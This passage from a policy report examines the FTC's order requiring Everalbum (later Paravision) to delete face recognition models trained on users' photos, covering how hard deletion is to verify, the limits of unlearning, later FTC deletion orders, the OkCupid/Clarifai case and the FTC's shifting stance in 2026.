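The FTC replied to two commenters, who both broadly supported the settlement. David Valentine of Florida objected that the consent rule did not apply to products offered only outside the United States. The FTC (2021) answered that foreign privacy laws, some perhaps stricter than the order, would cover those products, and that Section 5 would still bind Everalbum as an American company. If Everalbum offered the same product in the US and abroad, the consent rule would protect users everywhere.

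The World Privacy Forum raised more concerns, including that the order's definition of a face embedding might miss probabilistic embeddings, which represent a face as a range of likely values instead of a single list of numbers. A developer could then have argued that the order didn't cover its system. The FTC (2021) replied that the definition already included probabilistic embeddings. It gave similar answers to requests for a wider definition of biometric information and for a consent rule that also mentioned "utilizing" or "updating" a face recognition system. These answers are fairly convincing, because the existing wording is broad and recognising a face normally involves creating an embedding, which already requires consent.

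The group also called the absence of a fine "unacceptable" and warned that settlements without money could damage the FTC's reputation. The agency agreed that penalties can deter companies but repeated that it had no power to impose one.

The FTC issued the order unchanged, but it granted one of the World Privacy Forum's requests. Everalbum had to file a compliance report after a year, and the group wanted the FTC to publish it without waiting for a freedom-of-information request. The FTC cited "substantial public interest" in the deletion and promised to publish the report, except for trade secrets and other confidential business information. The company, by then renamed Paravision, later filed the report, and the FTC published a redacted copy.

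## Was the technology deleted, and did the remedy last?

Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, told the FTC under oath that it had made the deletions, but no public document describes how it did so or shows that anyone checked. The FTC continued to order other companies to delete models until at least January 2025. In March 2026, it did not require any deletion when it settled a similar case over another company's use of dating-app photos to train face recognition.

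### What the company reported

Doug Aley, still the chief executive, signed Paravision's compliance report on 5 May 2022. In its one sentence on the deletions, he stated that the company had "timely submitted written statements" to the FTC confirming that it "deleted the data required" under all three deletion clauses. Aley attached more than 30 signed staff receipts for copies of the order, but not the deletion statements.

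One of the three clauses covers only models, so "data" here presumably includes them. Aley didn't say how many models there were, where the company had kept copies, or how it destroyed them. The order required the report to describe "in detail" whether and how the company had complied with each provision, and one sentence hardly does that. The order relied on the threat of prosecution for perjury and penalties for violations, and did not require an outside inspection.

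The company probably did delete the models, since it had little reason to risk lying about them. It had closed Ever on 30 September 2020 and launched a model built without Ever's photos that same month, so the old models were already out of date when the order arrived. (Aley put the closure "approximately nine months" before the order. It was a little over seven.)

According to the report, Paravision was now training its software on public datasets, photos of employees who had agreed in writing, and images bought from suppliers outside the United States and the European Economic Area. The suppliers' contracts required them to get consent from the people pictured. Paravision's general counsel was also its senior vice-president for data acquisition.

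This is an improvement on taking pictures from family albums, but it still relies on somebody else to get much of the consent, as Everalbum's 2018 help article did. Unlike Ever's users, Paravision's suppliers had a contractual duty and were supposed to collect written releases, though Aley did not describe any check that they did. Paravision also reviewed the licences of the public datasets it used, but a licence from the photographer doesn't mean that the person in the picture agreed, as IBM's Flickr collection had shown.

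The order's rule on express consent had no effect on this business, since Paravision no longer offered any consumer products.

In May 2019, when the company was called Ever AI, it had no contracts with police or military bodies. By 2022, as Paravision, it offered its software to governments as well as businesses and said the software ranked among the highest in the United States and the world in NIST's tests. Its policy ruled out lethal autonomous weapons but allowed sales to police, military and intelligence agencies in the US, its close allies and other democracies if the company believed laws or procedures sufficiently governed the use. The FTC's order required the company to delete certain models but did not limit who could buy later ones.

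### Why deletion is hard to check

A trained model is a file of numbers, and anyone with access can copy it. Copies may be in backups, on test servers or on engineers' laptops, and customers who run the software on their own machines have copies too. An inspector who confirms that a particular file is gone can't easily rule out other copies.

A company's existing models can also help it train new ones, as Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out in *The Deletion Remedy*. For example, a company could buy a million unsorted photos, use its old model to group them by person, train a new model on the groups, and then delete the old one. The new model would never have processed any of the original users' photos, but some of its accuracy would come from them.

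The Everalbum order covered models developed "in whole or in part" using Ever users' biometric information, which might include a model made this way. Aley gave the FTC a narrower assurance, that the technology on sale "was not trained on" information collected through Ever. That would be true even if Paravision had used an old model to sort the new data. There is no evidence that it did this, but it still had at least some of the old models while building the replacement.

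Testing the finished software would probably not show whether the technology was deleted. The 2026 research on face embeddings described earlier suggests that a model trained on many people would hold only a faint trace of any one of them. An inspector would do better to examine the company's records, such as its training scripts, lists of image files and server logs. Paravision told the FTC that it kept the records the order required and would produce them on request, unless they were legally privileged. It is not publicly known whether the FTC ever requested them.

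Deletion also couldn't remove what the engineers had learned from building the old models, which presumably made the replacement quicker to build.

### Retraining and unlearning

Instead of only destroying a model, a company can replace it with one trained from scratch on the remaining data. If the company does this properly, the new model will not be influenced by the removed photos. Retraining is affordable for most face recognition models but very expensive for the largest language models. Wilf-Townsend cites estimates of about $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

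Approximate unlearning is meant to avoid this. The developer keeps the trained model and adjusts its parameters, aiming to make it behave as if it had never been trained on particular examples. Since the developer usually hasn't trained a model without those examples, it has nothing exact to compare the result with.

A good face recognition model also works on people it was never trained on, so testing whether a model still recognises someone would show very little about whether the influence of her photos has been removed. Suppose the trained model puts two photos of the mother whom the user tagged 0.5 apart, where a smaller distance means a closer match. A model that had never seen the mother might put them 0.6 apart. (These distances are invented.) If the developer pushes the photos apart until the distance is 1.2, the model fails to recognise the mother, but it is now unusually bad at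 her face, which is itself a sign that she was in the training data.

Unlearning, or removing the effect of particular data from a trained model, makes most sense when a few people want their data taken out of a large model that was expensive to train. Everalbum had trained on millions of faces from Ever, and unlearning that much data would have been harder than training a new model. The FTC required the company to destroy the models trained on those faces but left it free to retrain on other data. This rule was simpler to state than an unlearning requirement, and probably easier to enforce.

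The FTC has sometimes made exceptions for technical difficulty, but its Everalbum order included none. In 2023, by contrast, it ordered the camera maker Ring to delete models developed from customers' videos "unless such deletion is technically infeasible".

### Cambridge Analytica and the orders that followed

The FTC had already imposed model deletion on the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica in November 2019, as the law firm Mintz (2024) and Wilf-Townsend both point out, although commentators often describe the Everalbum order as the first of its kind. The FTC alleged that the consultancy had collected Facebook users' personal information after falsely claiming it would collect nothing that identified them, and had used it to train ad-targeting algorithms. The consultancy had to delete any work product, "including any algorithms or equations", that came even partly from that information.

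Cambridge Analytica had already shut down in 2018, so that order had little practical effect. Everalbum was probably the first company still in business to face one. Wilf-Townsend lists several later cases:

| Company | Date of order | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|---|
| WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) | March 2022 | It collected children's data unlawfully through a weight-loss app |
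| Ring | June 2023 | It mishandled customers' video recordings |
| Edmodo | June 2023 | Its education service broke the children's privacy law |
| Rite Aid | February 2024 | Its biased face recognition misidentified shoppers as criminals |
| X-Mode | April 2024 | It sold sensitive location data |
| Avast | June 2024 | It sold browsing data after promising to block tracking |
| Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla | January 2025 | They sold sensitive location data |

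The case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, extended the remedy to software that harmed people when the company used it. In most of the other cases, the company had allegedly obtained, kept or sold data improperly. Mintz noted that the Rite Aid case was also the first in which the FTC used its unfairness power against an allegedly discriminatory use of AI.

The FTC did not order companies to delete their models every time it could have. In 2023, it accused Amazon of unlawfully keeping children's voice recordings from Alexa devices and using them to train speech recognition. Amazon had to stop using recordings that it should have deleted, but it could keep the models it had already trained.

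The legal basis for model deletion is thin. No statute deals specifically with it, and as of 2025 no court had ruled on it, according to Wilf-Townsend. The FTC settles nearly all its privacy cases, so companies agree to the remedy before a judge can consider it.

### Is it a fair penalty?

Supporters of deleting the model argue that a company that collects data unlawfully usually wants to use it, so letting the company keep the model lets it keep much of the benefit. The model may also go on causing harm after the data is deleted, including to people whose data was never collected. A large enough fine could also deter companies, but regulators would have to work out how large, and harm to privacy is hard to price. The FTC had no power to fine Everalbum in this case. Rebecca Slaughter, the former acting chair, wanted to use the remedy to show companies that unlawfully collecting data to train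 AI was "not worth it".

Everalbum's experience is weak evidence of deterrence. The company used Ever's photos for up to three years, during which it built a reputation and signed up customers. It already had a replacement when it deleted the models, so it seems to have lost little that it still needed. A company that couldn't replace its data so easily would have more to fear.

Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, accepts the case for deletion but objects to what he calls a "no bad bytes" rule. Under the FTC's wording, a company must destroy a model if any of its training data was unlawful, no matter how small the amount or how innocent the mistake. His example is the complete works of Shakespeare, which come to about 1.18 million tokens (the words and parts of words that a language model processes), while GPT-4 reportedly trained on 13 trillion. If using Shakespeare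 had been unlawful, OpenAI would have to destroy the whole model over 0.000009% of its data.

Such a rule could discourage companies from building useful models. It would also give anyone with a small claim great leverage in a lawsuit, since the defendant might pay almost anything to save its main product. Wilf-Townsend adds that the comparison with disgorgement, which makes wrongdoers hand over their profits, works against the FTC because courts limit disgorgement to gains that came from the wrong.

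He thinks courts should first estimate how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion is usually fair. If not, a court should consider whether the company knowingly broke the law, how deletion would affect each side and the public, and whether a milder remedy would work. A regulator should take extra care, because it can't bargain as a private plaintiff could. A plaintiff who wins a deletion order may let the company keep the model in return for payment, but if the FTC did so, it would in effect be selling permission to keep the proceeds of lawbreaking.

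Wilf-Townsend thinks the FTC's uses of the remedy so far, including against Everalbum, were plausibly proportionate. Everalbum's models were specialised tools that relied heavily on users' photos. The company also used public datasets, but any competitor could get those, so much of the models' commercial value probably came from the photos that only Everalbum had.

His argument is persuasive about how much the photos contributed, but less persuasive about whether Everalbum obtained them unlawfully. He describes the FTC as alleging that the company misled users about their control over face recognition training, but the FTC never charged the company over the training, and three of the four datasets predated the misleading help article. A court applying his test would first have to decide which photos counted as unlawful data, and it might have found that few did.

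The order could also have hurt third parties, since a business that had bought Ever AI's software in good faith could have lost it. The harm was probably small because Paravision had launched its new model about eight months before the order. Customers of a company with no replacement would suffer more, as would anyone who had built another product on the deleted model.

### OkCupid and Clarifai

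The closest later case also began with press coverage in 2019. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler, founder of the AI company Clarifai, asked a co-founder of the dating site OkCupid for its data, writing that OkCupid "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data for this". Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) quotes the email from court documents. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. The FTC alleged that OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million users' photos, along with location and other information, without contractual limits on their use. OkCupid's privacy policy didn't allow this, and users had no chance to refuse. Clarifai trained face recognition models on the photos.

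The New York Times reported on the arrangement in 2019, and the FTC opened an investigation that took almost seven years, partly because the FTC had to go to court to make OkCupid's owner, Match, hand over documents. The FTC also accused the companies of trying to obstruct the investigation and hide the sharing.

The FTC announced its settlement with OkCupid and Match on 30 March 2026, after a 2–0 vote. The companies agreed not to misrepresent how they handle personal data. According to Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing*, they made no admissions and paid no money, but took on record-keeping and reporting duties under a 20-year order. The settlement resembles Everalbum's in those respects, but it did not require anyone to delete photos or models.

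This may be partly because Everalbum had both made the promises to users and built the models, while OkCupid made the promises and Clarifai built the models. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of any wrongdoing, and an order against OkCupid could not easily have covered Clarifai's models. The FTC could have tried to bring a case against Clarifai, or required OkCupid to ask Clarifai to delete the photos, but it did neither in the settlement.

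Clarifai deleted them anyway, and on 7 April it certified to the FTC that the data was gone, according to a document that Reuters saw. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models built from the photos and had never passed the data to anyone else. As Reuters reports it, the certification to the FTC covered the data but not the models. It is not clear whether the FTC had asked for either statement.

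Trahan called the deletion "a step in the right direction" but said the FTC should never have settled for less. An FTC spokesman called the matter "completely baseless" and accused Democrats of manufacturing it.

Clarifai did not tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether the models survive elsewhere, either licensed to other companies or in later models derived from them. After as much as 12 years, Clarifai had presumably already gained most of the benefit. Like Ever's users, OkCupid's users got a company's assurance that the models were gone, but in OkCupid's case the FTC had no order that it could enforce if the assurance proved false.

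### The FTC's position in 2026

On the day of the OkCupid settlement, Mark Meador, a Republican FTC commissioner, told a privacy conference in Washington that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, took this as a sign that the remedy might disappear. They also quoted him as saying that "all options are definitely on the table" but that "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem". Grande (2026), in *FTC's Meador Eyeing Platform Design In Kids' Safety Reviews*, instead emphasized that the agency could impose more "extreme" remedies when necessary.

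Both readings fit his words. He was also speaking for himself, not the agency (Duball, *IAPP Global Summit 2026*, 2026). His test for a remedy was whether it adequately solved "the harm that was alleged in the complaint" (Kelley Drye, *IAPP Global Privacy Summit 2026*, 2026). By that standard, the Everalbum order looks vulnerable. Deleting the photos of people who had closed their accounts matched a harm the FTC had alleged, but deleting the models mainly addressed the training, which the FTC hadn't charged.

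Later cases suggest that the FTC has not stopped requiring companies to delete data. In 2026 it finalised an order requiring an education technology company to delete data within 90 days, Alston & Bird report. But a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy required no deletion. When TikTok agreed in August 2026 to pay $400 million over similar allegations, the Justice Department specified nothing beyond the payment, according to DW. Children's privacy law allows fines, so the government had another way to punish those companies. It has no such option for a first deception offence like Everalbum's or OkCupid's.

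In July 2025 the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation" (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*). The agency can reopen a final order if the facts or the law have changed, or if the public interest requires it (FTC, *Rytr Order*). In December 2025 it used this power to cancel its order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The commissioners concluded that the original complaint had not described a violation of the law.

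There is no sign that the FTC has reopened the Everalbum order, which is due to run until 2041. The case against Everalbum is harder to dismiss than the one against Rytr because it rests on false statements to customers, and DiResta finds that the current FTC still pursues deception cases. Cancelling the order would free Paravision from its remaining duties but would not restore the deleted models.
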